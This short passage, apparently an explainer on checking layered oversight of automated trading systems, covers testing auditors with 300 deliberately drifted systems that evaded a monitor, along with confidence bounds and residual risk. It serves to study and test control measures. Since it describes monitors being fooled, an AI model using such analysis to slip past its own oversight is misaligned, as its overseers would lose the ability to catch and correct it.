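The audit is the hardest link to test. The fund has to find 300 drifted systems that fooled the monitor and mix them with ordinary ones, so that the auditors don't know which is which. The auditors should review the actual trades during their normal hours. If they examined each test case with unusual care, the result would be a poor guide to how well they audit in an ordinary year.

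Even if these tests produce no failures, each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the assessor can be only about 85% confident that all three hold. Raising that confidence to 95% would take about 410 failure-free trials per link instead of 300.

The assessor also has to consider whether the deliberately drifted systems were realistic. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they weren't, and that the monitor and the auditors would both miss drift that arises naturally. This adds 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, to the yearly risk, which is a hundred times the fund's claim. The assessor could then defend a figure of about 1 in 10,000, and would need to see the monitor and the auditors catch natural drift before accepting a lower one.
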